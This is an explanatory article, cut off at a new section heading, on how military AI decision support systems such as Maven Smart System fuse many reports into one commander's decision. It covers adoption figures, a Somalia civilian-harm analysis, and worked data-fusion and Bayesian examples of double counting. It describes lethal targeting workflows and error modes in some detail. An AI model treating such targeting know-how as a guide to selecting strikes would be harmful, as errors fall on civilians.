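# AI in defence decision-making: how many threats are combined into a single decision

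## How many threats become one decision

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to gather information, assess it and present options to a person who decides. Armed forces and security agencies use such systems to read reports, rank threats by urgency and recommend a response. The decision-maker, who may be a general, a duty officer or a minister, has limited forces and little time, and usually faces several problems at once.

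Synthesis means reducing many reports or judgements to one picture, ranking, summary or recommendation. Staff officers did this with maps and telephones long before AI, and some of the difficulties have stayed the same.

### One morning at a regional headquarters

In a fictional example, a headquarters commands the forces of one region, at what Western armed forces call the operational level. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) describes this level as an interface that turns strategic objectives into tactical actions and also deals with other state and non-state bodies. At six in the morning, the commander has five issues to deal with.

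| Issue | What has come in | What nobody at the headquarters knows |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | Satellite images show that launchers have left their base | Whether the crews are exercising, hiding or preparing to fire |
| Merchant ship | An informant claims that a ship carries weapons parts | Whether the informant is right |
| Port | Hackers have broken into the port's control system | Who they are and what they can switch off |
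| Air base | Pilots report jamming of satellite navigation nearby | Where the jammer is and who runs it |
| Militia drones | Radio intercepts and local posts suggest that drones are massing | How many there are and where they will go |

The commander has one surveillance squadron, which can watch one place properly. It must leave by half past six, when its refuelling aircraft takes off. Of the five issues, the ship has the closest real parallel. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

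Thirty minutes might be enough for any one of these five issues. But if 200 reports on them arrived overnight and each took two minutes to read, one officer would need 400 minutes to read them all. Fourteen officers working in parallel would finish in about 29 minutes, but they would not have compared notes.

Sharing information about the incidents matters because they may have common causes. The jamming may be meant to hide the launchers, and the hackers may be clearing the way for the ship. There are 52 ways to sort five incidents into groups that share a cause, from five unrelated events to one coordinated attack. For ten incidents, there are 115,975. No staff checks every grouping, but the right place for the squadron depends on which one is true. If the jammer is protecting the launchers, one flight could provide information about both.

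### How a staff does the work without AI

Headquarters handle the volume of information by dividing it among staff sections. The US Army's traditional scheme has separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and civil-military affairs, and a chief of staff who coordinates them. Under the manual text *Staff Positions*, each coordinating officer is responsible for one or more broad fields of interest. At the fictional headquarters, nobody has all the information. The intelligence section has the satellite images and the informant's claim, while operations knows whether the squadron's crews have rested. Logistics knows which cargoes the army expects through the port this week, and the civil-military section knows whom to call there.

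Each section keeps a running estimate, a current assessment of its own field. According to *Exercising Command and Control*, a chapter of US Army doctrine, staff members develop these estimates during planning and update them throughout the operation. The sections also share a map, the common operational picture, which shows everyone the same units and incidents.

A set procedure then leads from the estimates to a choice. In the U.S. Army's 1997 manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, it has seven steps. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, and develops, analyses and compares courses of action. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the orders. A course of action is one complete option put before a commander. For the fictional morning, one might be to send the squadron to the launchers, ask the navy to shadow the ship, leave the port to the national cyber agency, and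 move aircraft away from the jamming. Each option covers both where the single squadron goes and what happens to the four issues it will not be watching.

To compare such options, staffs often score them against weighted criteria. This method is easy to get wrong. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) needed an official change two years later to correct errors in its instructions for weighting criteria. Finally, the staff briefs the commander. *ST 101-5*, an Army staff text of the 1990s, has a fixed format for the decision briefing and separate formats for the briefings that lead up to it.

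In a large air campaign, this can take days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes the American planning cycle for deliberate air strikes, which routinely handles hundreds of targets and takes 72 hours. Strategic guidance takes the first 12 hours. Over the next 24, planners develop targets and merge the nominations into one prioritised list. In an overlapping stage, other planners match weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers to the targets. Writing the order that assigns the missions takes six hours. Planners have built most of the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies at different commands stop matching. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two authors saw General Tommy Franks's frustration at having to wait three or four days to strike targets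 that had only just become priorities.

Human staffs have weaknesses besides slowness. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects experience from US units, found that the running estimates displayed in one type of command-post cell did not give commanders enough information to understand the fight and make decisions. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, the usual templates put conclusions and recommendations last, which makes the most important part an afterthought. The Center also warns in its guidance on the planning process that errors made in the early steps cause more trouble as planning goes on. AI should therefore be compared with staffs as they actually work, including when they are tired and their slides are out of date.

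A commander's instinct may reverse even good staff work, as *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a 2020 US Army guide for staff officers, acknowledges with some humour. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called this instinct *coup d'œil*, which Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, define as a "cultivated capacity for rapid holistic synthesis". They say it grows through practice and experience, and argue that AI in command erodes it. If they are right, a commander who has stopped forming a picture of the situation has little basis for questioning the one the AI presents.

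Governments do similar work on a longer timescale, combining many agencies' reporting into one paper. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council coordinates National Intelligence Estimates among the intelligence agencies. An agency that disagrees with a judgement can record its dissent in the text, which is useful because a single agreed sentence would hide the disagreement. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee agrees assessments for ministers.

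Computers have been used for this work for decades. In 1991 the US military began using DART, a program that schedules transport and lets planners test whether a plan is logistically possible. Its developers built the prototype in eight weeks, and planners used it to move forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War. Deep Green, a later project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was meant to support commanders more directly. One component simulated where a human commander's plan might lead, and another assessed the possible futures by likelihood, usefulness and flexibility and selected the best choices to show the commander.

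### Why armed forces want more help

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI can process more information than a human commander, more quickly and without sleep, and this is the main argument for using it. They call it a presumption that militaries using AI will make both faster and better decisions. The gain in speed is easier to show. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that one of its tools cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. That is the developer's own figure, and it measures time rather than accuracy. Still, saving about 18 minutes would matter to a headquarters that has only half an hour.

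Fatigue is also a problem. *ATP 5-0.2-1* describes staff work as long hours, a lot of caffeine and bleary-eyed staring at a map. Software does not tire as reports accumulate, but a tired officer still has to check its output at the end of a night shift, so the benefit depends on how much checking the output needs.

More processing will not answer every question a commander has. An earlier review by CSET treats "What will the enemy do?" as a question with irreducible uncertainty, meaning doubt that no amount of data removes. A system that reads all 200 reports can establish where the launchers were at five o'clock, and perhaps what such movements have meant in the past. It cannot establish what the enemy intends to do with them next, because the enemy may not have decided and the crews may not have their orders yet.

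### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Definitions of decision support systems vary in breadth. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, define them as computerised tools that can do one or more of three things: describe, predict or recommend. At the fictional headquarters, a tool might flag the launcher images, forecast the drones' route or propose a destination for the squadron. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use a narrower definition. Their system has to take in data of many kinds, generate insights for individual users, let users build their own displays, automate steps that carry out a decision, share its knowledge base and connect directly to existing military systems. That definition fits a large platform such as Maven Smart System,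 the US military's main AI decision support system, built by Palantir. The broader definition is better for tracing errors, because a small filter that hides one report can change a decision just as a large platform can.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that selects and engages targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, sensor readings that match a general target profile, such as a vehicle's shape or radar signature, trigger the use of force. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and mines fit the definition. The paper expressly excludes decision support systems from its scope.

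In practice, autonomous weapons and decision support systems differ in what happens after a mistake. Blanchard and Bruun take the case of a civilian whom a system has wrongly identified as a combatant. An autonomous weapon will attack unless something prevents it, whereas a decision support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the identification and acts on it. The safety of a decision support system therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output. Decision support can also help to choose targets before a mission and assess the damage afterwards, while an autonomous weapon works only during the mission.

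A setting can change a system from one of the two to the other. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air defence missile system. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently. Software can also have considerable influence when a human makes the final decision, because a tool that ranks targets affects which ones its user sees and concentrates on. Rosen and Anderson-Samways go further in *AI Decision Support Systems*, arguing that these systems structure the choice before the human is involved.

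### From five issues to one approval

Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate this with an imagined targeting case. Software merges intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, then gives analysts a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and sources. An analyst picks a target and asks for options, which the software generates. Officers then weigh the risks before a commander authorises any action. Including the briefing, the process has five steps: combining, ranking, summarising, comparing and approving.

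Combining turns the 200 reports into an assessment of each of the five issues. Engineers call this data fusion when it merges reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate. Ranking puts the five issues in order, often by a threat score, a number that stands for urgency or importance. The summary puts the result on a page that the commander can read in two minutes. It may be drafted by a language model, an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and writes documents. Comparing sets the courses of action side by side. Finally, the commander personally approves a recommendation, which turns it into an order.

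Each step leaves information out. A combined assessment loses the wording of the original reports and, unless the system is designed to keep it, their provenance, which is the record of where each piece of information came from, when, and what was done to it. A ranking doesn't show how far apart the threats are, so a near tie between the launchers and the drones looks the same as a wide gap. A one-page summary has little room to explain uncertainty. A comparison covers only the options that a person or program included. Leaving information out isn't a fault in itself, since giving a commander all 200 reports would be no help, but it becomes a problem when the missing information would have changed the decision.

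Suppose that three of the 200 reports, read together, show that the jamming began ten minutes after the launchers left their base. The software sorts reports by location, so it files two of them under the air base and one under the launchers, and the connection is lost. The ranking then treats the launchers and the jamming as separate, moderate problems and puts the drones first. The summary reports that ranking accurately. Every option sends the squadron to the drones, and the options differ only in how they handle everything else. At 06:25 the commander approves the best of them. Every step after the first has worked correctly on the information it received. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it did not flag, would make the mistake harder to catch. But even a sceptical commander, with a clear summary and five minutes left,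 would have no particular reason to ask for those three reports.

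## The systems in use and what they have achieved

Several armed forces already use software that does parts of this work. The best documented is Maven Smart System, which has spread from one American army corps to every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport. Less is public about the systems of Ukraine, China and NATO. For all of these systems, more information is available about their speed than their accuracy.

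### What Maven Smart System does

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, distinguishes Maven's computer vision algorithms, which detect vehicles, people and other objects in images, from Maven Smart System, a single display that brings the feeds together. Claims about Maven often treat the two as one, although the evidence for each comes from different years and tasks.

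The display draws on intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, among other feeds. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, took in 179 data sources. Officials say that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25,000 officers, each working an eight-hour shift. But "processing" can mean anything from indexing a page for search to summarising it, and the figure doesn't show how many pages affect what a commander sees.

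A Maven user sees a map on which yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue boxes mark friendly forces or places not to strike. In a tool called Target Workbench, the user approves or rejects targets, puts them in order and sends them to a weapon system. Another tool recommends which aircraft and munitions to assign to each target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how to select a target at a Palantir conference in 2026 and described it as "Left click, right click, left click." Maven also contains language models. At the start of the 2026 war with Iran, one of them was Claude, made by Anthropic, which has since left the programme.

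The table applies the six functions from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's definition of a decision support system to the fictional headquarters.

| Function | What the software does | At the fictional headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of all kinds and keeps one knowledge base up to date | Loads the 200 reports, the satellite images and the crews' rest records |
| Generate | Produces information suited to each user's job | Shows the air officer which aircraft the jamming affects, and the logistics officer which cargoes are stuck at the port |
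| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | Lets an intelligence officer put the launchers and the jamming on one timeline |
| Automate | Carries out steps that follow a decision | Writes the squadron's order once the commander has approved it |
| Share | Gives other authorised users all or part of the knowledge base | Sends the navy the report on the ship without the informant's name |
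| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Passes the order to the squadron's planning software without retyping |

The US Army already uses Maven to automate tasks and connect systems. When a person approves a target, Maven sends the target data and the order to fire to AFATDS, the system through which the Army and Marines control their artillery. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes one possible cause of strikes on the wrong place. Many of the other examples Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give illustrate what such software could do.

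The functions can also work against each other. The timeline in the third row would have shown the connection between the launchers and the jamming only to an officer who already suspected one. If the software removes too much detail before sharing the report about the ship, the navy may not realise that the claim depends entirely on one informant.

### From targeting to routine staff work

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an army headquarters at Fort Bragg, first experimented with Maven in August 2020. The test "did not go especially well", Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, put active users at 20,000. The agency analyses American satellite imagery and at the time ran much of the Maven programme. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research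 official, said that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the increase to the war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury.

In these figures, a person who files one report a month counts the same as a targeting officer. Access and use can also differ widely, as in the Marine Corps. Since 1 October 2026, its licence has allowed every command, including the reserves, to open accounts on any applicable network. Before that, only certain commands had access, and only through a secret network. Terrill reports that some 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit, a small part of the force that may now have accounts.

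The Marines have also replaced their manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, so units now report into the same platform that shows commanders the overall situation. According to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Stanley's office says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyse data. Staffs that share one system spend less time reconciling mismatched spreadsheets, but a mismatch sometimes reveals a mistake. If the only copy of a location is wrong, every section sees the same error and their agreement looks like confirmation.

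In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, directed the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. The military plans money for a program of record year after year, so its funding is more secure than an experiment's. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on the Maven contract to more than $1 billion in 2025.

The use of these systems in logistics is less advanced. Williamson (2025), in *Contracting personnel use AI, Maven Smart System simulation during warfighter exercise*, describes contracting and supply staff using Maven in a training exercise at Fort Bragg in February 2025. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven to ammunition. Maven already holds the planned targets and could use them to forecast how many shells each artillery unit will need. It would also need data on how much ammunition each unit has left,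 where the trucks are and which roads are open. Much of this information reaches headquarters in logistics reports that, by their account, have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

Readiness, meaning whether people and equipment are fit for a task, raises the same problem. In an example from the same study, a target requires four cruise missiles of one type, and the software finds two available pilots and two aircraft that can carry two missiles each. Unless the knowledge base includes the squadron's training records, the software cannot determine whether those pilots are qualified to use the missile, and it may recommend a mission they cannot carry out. The study also proposes using AI for the air tasking cycle, where such details determine whether a plan works. Stanley said in September 2026 that the military was "really good" at tactical uses of its data but not yet good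 at connecting it with supply chains. Maven is therefore established for targeting and reporting, but its use for supply and readiness is still mostly a plan.

### Other systems

GenAI.mil is a more general tool, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to its roughly three million military, civilian and contract staff. They can use commercial language models, beginning with Google's Gemini, to do research and to draft and summarise documents. Most of this is office work, well below the level of a commander's decision. But a summary that a junior analyst makes with it can be in a commander's briefing the same day, and the commander may not know that a language model wrote it.

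Agent Network, a more ambitious project, is meant to develop AI agents (programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own) for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI memorandum of January 2026 made it one of the department's priority projects. The memorandum sets a goal, so it is not evidence that agents do this work reliably.

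NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's military operations, and planned to start using it within 30 days. The alliance expected it to combine intelligence, support targeting and planning, and speed up decisions. This does not show how much NATO's commanders rely on the system.

Ukraine's Delta has had more use in war. It combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people on a shared digital map, which soldiers can open on laptops, tablets and phones. This gives frontline units and higher headquarters much of the same information and helps them find targets and coordinate drones. Delta is mainly for sharing information, and AI is one part of it, so its success in war would be weak evidence for the value of AI recommendations. Israel's Gospel and Lavender are narrower systems that help produce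 targets.

For China, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention only experimentation with strategic and tactical decision support. In 2024, researchers at a Chinese military college described an AI "commander" that runs simulated campaigns in a laboratory. This shows an interest in automating the work of senior officers, but Chinese military secrecy makes it hard to tell whether any headquarters uses such a system in real operations.

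Intelligence agencies and Germany's foreign ministry use similar tools further from the battlefield. The CIA has built Osiris, which uses a language model to write annotated summaries of unclassified material for analysts. In September 2025, Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for Maven, predicted that the system would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. The German ministry's tool, PREVIEW, analyses data for early signs of political crises abroad.

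Civil emergency managers face a similar problem to the fictional commander with one squadron. They receive many reports at once and have too few teams, so they may have to choose between a blocked road and a damaged hospital. In November 2025 the Alaska Army National Guard used Maven for disaster response, again in an exercise. The system combined road maps with earthquake data from the US Geological Survey, and helped staff to track requests for assistance and match them with available resources.

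### Twenty people for two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people used it to do targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's 2026 report uses the figure as a benchmark for what AI might do elsewhere. The figure comes from earlier work by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. That work led to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, which describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps and a group of technology companies developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The 2026 report is also from CSET and doesn't independently confirm the figure.

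Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the study compared the corps's targeting staff, using Maven, with the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and, according to the study, is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. The study found that the corps had matched the cell's targeting performance.

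Computers, networks and digital maps improved a great deal between the 2003 team and the 2022 team, so some of the saving would have come without any AI. To isolate Maven's contribution, researchers would have to give the same targets to two 2022 staffs, one with Maven and one with the other software of that year. If the corps achieved its result in exercises, it also did so without the confusion and losses of an invasion. Those exercises continue, and the U.S. Department of War describes one in December 2025 in which troops tested drones and shared targeting data through Maven.

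The figure of 20 also leaves out work that has moved out of the headquarters. People labelled at least four million images to train Maven's algorithms, and engineers have to maintain the software and its data feeds. The rest of the saving in labour may come as much from reorganisation as from algorithms, because soldiers and engineers spent two years adapting the system and the corps's procedures after the poor first test.

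The saving is still real. A staff that no longer copies target data by hand from one system to another needs fewer people, and even a saving one-tenth as large would be valuable. But the ratio of 100 to 1 compares how many people two organisations in different decades needed for a given output. It doesn't isolate AI's effect or measure how many targets each team got wrong.

It could also encourage commanders to cut too many staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves warn that leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgements still require. According to Army Times, the ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

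In the war with Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Officials report more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and Stanley reports 13,000 over 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. After the first day, the pace fell to roughly a third of that day's total. The first-day total may reflect how many targets planners had prepared before the war more than how fast Maven could find new ones.

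Another problem with the tenfold comparison is that it implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the existing planning cycle for air strikes routinely handles hundreds. The two sources may be counting different things, such as targets planned and targets struck. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and political orders, none of which Maven supplies. The totals show that American forces sustained a very high rate of attack while using the system, but not how much lower the rate would have been without it or whether each target was what the staff believed it to be.

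### Civilian harm in Somalia

Finding more targets helps only if the software finds the right ones and staff interpret them correctly. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of an Airwars investigation, reports the account of a passenger called Barakat, who says he was a farm labourer on his way home. He lost an arm and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The algorithm had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection didn't show who was inside or where they were going.

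One case cannot show whether Maven makes such harm more or less common, so Shabibi looked at Somalia, where Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes since 2007. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven's algorithms arrived there in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that month with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row of the table was calculated from them by division.

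| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

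The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). Even if the true risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a quarter of the time. The shares are rounded, so the real gap may be somewhat larger, but there were too few strikes to establish whether the risk rose.

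A bigger problem is that the rules for strikes changed nine months before Maven arrived. In March 2017, President Donald Trump reportedly issued a directive designating parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* found that air strikes had been infrequent until then and increased dramatically afterwards. According to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded American forces in Africa, said the looser rules let the military attack targets more quickly, which would explain the faster pace without AI. Lower-ranking officers also gained the authority to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

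This affects the comparison because the two years before Maven include about fifteen months under the old rules and nine under the new ones, while the two years after it fall entirely under the new rules. If, for illustration, American forces had carried out one strike a month under the old rules, the remaining 49 of the 64 earlier strikes would have taken place in the nine months after the change, at about 5.4 a month. Two years at that pace would produce about 131 strikes without any contribution from Maven, compared with the 153 Airwars counted in the two years after it.

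The death counts depend on which reports Airwars includes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page covering almost nineteen years, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths in incidents that US forces had confirmed or for which Airwars judged the reporting fair. US forces had confirmed five deaths. The minimum figures for Shabibi's two periods add up to 104, which is more than the minimum of 91 for the whole campaign. His comparison may therefore include less well-supported allegations, or Airwars may have revised its records since. If reporting from Somalia improved over the four years, some of the increase would come from better counting.

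The comparison also mostly tests an early form of the technology, the first computer vision algorithms, because it ends in December 2019, eight months before the XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven Smart System. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that those algorithms detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the algorithms on drone footage from that country.

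Maven may still have contributed to the harm. It was meant to find more targets and speed up strikes, and the numbers of strikes and deaths both rose after it arrived. It may also have prevented some deaths by helping crews see civilians, while other changes increased the total. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a narrower claim than the headline's. He acknowledges that other factors contributed and that establishing AI's role from such records is nearly impossible.

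A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets, but the Pentagon keeps classified which strikes used Maven. Researchers could instead compare the nine months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the months that followed. This would require only dated records of strikes, though nine months would give a small sample. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, and researchers could use either comparison to test that claim.

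## Combining reports into one picture

The trouble at the fictional headquarters began with a failure of data fusion, when the software filed three related reports under two different issues. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes Maven as a data-fusion and decision-support program. In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), a US Central Command spokesman says that AI does the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. The analysts' work therefore depends on how well the AI screens the data.

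### From detection to assessment

Fusion starts when a sensor or a person detects something and reports it. Software or staff then group the reports that concern the same object, update the estimate of each object, and assess what the objects mean together.

Suppose a radio intercept puts the militia's drones at kilometre 10 of a road, with a typical error of 2 km, and a local post puts them at kilometre 14, with a typical error of 4 km. If the two errors are independent, the typical gap between two reports of the same group is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 km. These reports are 4 km apart, so the software can treat them as one group of drones. If the post had put the drones at kilometre 30, the gap would be 20 km, about four and a half times the typical one, and the software should open a record for a second group.

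To update the estimate, the software weights each report by one over its error squared. The intercept gets a weight of 1/4 and the post 1/16, or 80% and 20% of the total. The combined position is kilometre 10.8, with a typical error of 1.8 km, smaller than either report's. The Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking moving objects, repeats this calculation with each new report and predicts the object's movement between reports.

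Matching the wrong reports gives a wrong result with no visible sign of the error. If the software merged the reports from kilometres 10 and 30, it would place the drones at kilometre 14, where there may be nothing, and still give a typical error of 1.8 km. The opposite mistake, splitting one group into two records, would make the militia look twice as strong as it is.

Engineers usually describe fusion with a model that a panel of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research body, developed in the 1980s. A revision in the late 1990s added Level 0.

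| JDL level | What it estimates | At the fictional headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0: signal | Features in raw sensor data | A patch of an image has the outline of a vehicle |
| 1: object | What one object is, where it is and how it moves | The vehicle is a missile launcher heading north |
| 2: situation | How objects relate to each other | The jammer is protecting the launchers |
| 3: impact | What could happen next and what it would do | The launchers could hit the port |
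| 4: process refinement | What to observe next | The squadron should watch the launchers |

The levels are types of work, and a system may do them in any order or all at once. Some are easier to test than others. Engineers can test a Level 1 estimate by parking a truck at a known spot and measuring the error. To test Level 2, they would need many past cases in which they knew for certain whether a jammer was protecting launchers, and few such cases exist. The software in the fictional example went wrong at Level 2, and its Level 1 estimates could all have been correct.

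### Bayes' rule and the ship

Whether the merchant ship carries weapons parts is a yes-or-no question. Bayes' rule gives the method for updating the answer, and its odds form is the easiest to use:

odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The starting odds come from the base rate, which is how common something is. If 2% of ships on this route carry weapons parts, the odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose informants report 40% of the ships that carry parts and 5% of the ships that do not. The ratio is then 40/5, or 8.

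One such report raises the odds that a ship is carrying parts to 8:49, a probability of 14%. Counting ships gives the same answer. Of 1,000 ships, 20 carry parts, and informants report 8 of them. They also report 49 of the 980 harmless ships, so only 8 of the 57 reported ships, or 14%, carry parts.

Suppose a port agent and a foreign intelligence service make the same claim as the informant, and each of their reports also has a likelihood ratio of 8. The three reports are independent if a false report about a harmless ship from one source doesn't make a false report from another more likely. In that case, the ratios multiply to 512 and the odds become 512 to 49, a probability of about 91%. If the agent and the foreign service both heard the story from the informant, their reports add nothing and the probability stays at about 14%.

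| Assumption about the reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the ship carries parts |
|---|---|---|
| All three repeat one source | 8 | 14% |
| 10% chance that all three repeat one source | About 19 | 28% |
| Three independent reports, each with a ratio of 4 | 64 | 57% |
| Three independent reports, each with a ratio of 8 | 512 | 91% |

The 28% is lower than most people would guess because when a harmless ship attracts three matching reports, a shared source is almost always the reason. Three independent sources would all wrongly report the same harmless ship only once in 8,000 times, whereas a single source does so once in 20. Averaging 91% and 14%, weighted by how likely each case was before the reports arrived, ignores this difference and gives about 84%. A small doubt about independence therefore removes most of the confidence that the second and third reports seemed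 to add.

The inputs are also much less certain than the arithmetic. Engineers can measure a radar's likelihood ratio in trials, but an analyst has to estimate an informant's. If the analyst uses 8 for each of three independent reports when the correct value is 4, the calculated probability will be 91% instead of 57%. A commander who sees only the final percentage cannot detect the error.

### Reports that repeat one source

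Double counting, or counting the same evidence more than once, happened before computers, but digital systems make it harder to spot because each copy of a claim can acquire a new author, date and format. The informant's story might reach the headquarters as an embassy cable, a partner's intelligence report and an entry in a shipping database. A language model that paraphrases all three also removes the repeated phrases that might have alerted a careful reader.

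Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* gives a hypothetical example from a military exercise. One AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, another turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing as background and proposes an urgent response. In the process, the label identifying the strike as part of an exercise is lost. An officer then sees three consistent documents, all based on one invented event.

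After the false report on a Chinese ship, the former US Air Force intelligence officer Jacquelyn Schneider told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always made this mistake by failing to ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the data's origin.

Two computers can also double count without human involvement. Suppose the headquarters sends the navy an estimate of the ship's position with a typical error of 2 km, and the navy's system sends it back as its own. If the headquarters treats the returned estimate as new, its software will reduce the calculated error to 1.4 km. Another such exchange would reduce it to 1 km, although nobody has looked at the ship again.

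Provenance tracking directly addresses double counting. Each original observation gets an identifier, and every summary, translation or estimate that draws on it keeps that identifier. Before multiplying likelihood ratios, the software traces each report to its origin and counts each origin once. An informant's name can stay secret, because an arbitrary number is enough to show that two reports share a source. This works only if every organisation uses the same numbers, and a foreign service may refuse to share even those.

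Provenance records also don't show dependence between reports that arises outside the records. Two informants who have never met may both have believed a rumour they heard in the same bar, and their reports would still have different identifiers.

When the reports' origins are unknown, engineers can use covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997 for combining estimates whose errors may be related to an unknown degree. Ordinary fusion adds up the information in two estimates, measured as one over the error squared. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of that information instead, so combining an estimate with a copy of itself leaves it unchanged.

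Suppose one report locates the jammer to within 1 km east to west but only 4 km north to south, and another does the reverse. Ordinary fusion gives a typical error of 0.97 km in each direction. Covariance intersection, with equal weights, gives a larger error of 1.37 km, but it doesn't overstate its precision however closely the two reports' errors are related, provided that neither report understated its own error.

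For a yes-or-no claim such as the ship's cargo, the equivalent cautious method is to count only the strongest of the three reports, which gives 14%. If the three sources are in fact independent, the reports justify 91%, and the headquarters may let a ship pass because it relied on the lower figure. Conservative methods suit cases where a false alarm would do more damage than a missed threat. When there is time, tracing the sources is better than assuming either that they are independent or that they overlap.

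### Dempster–Shafer theory

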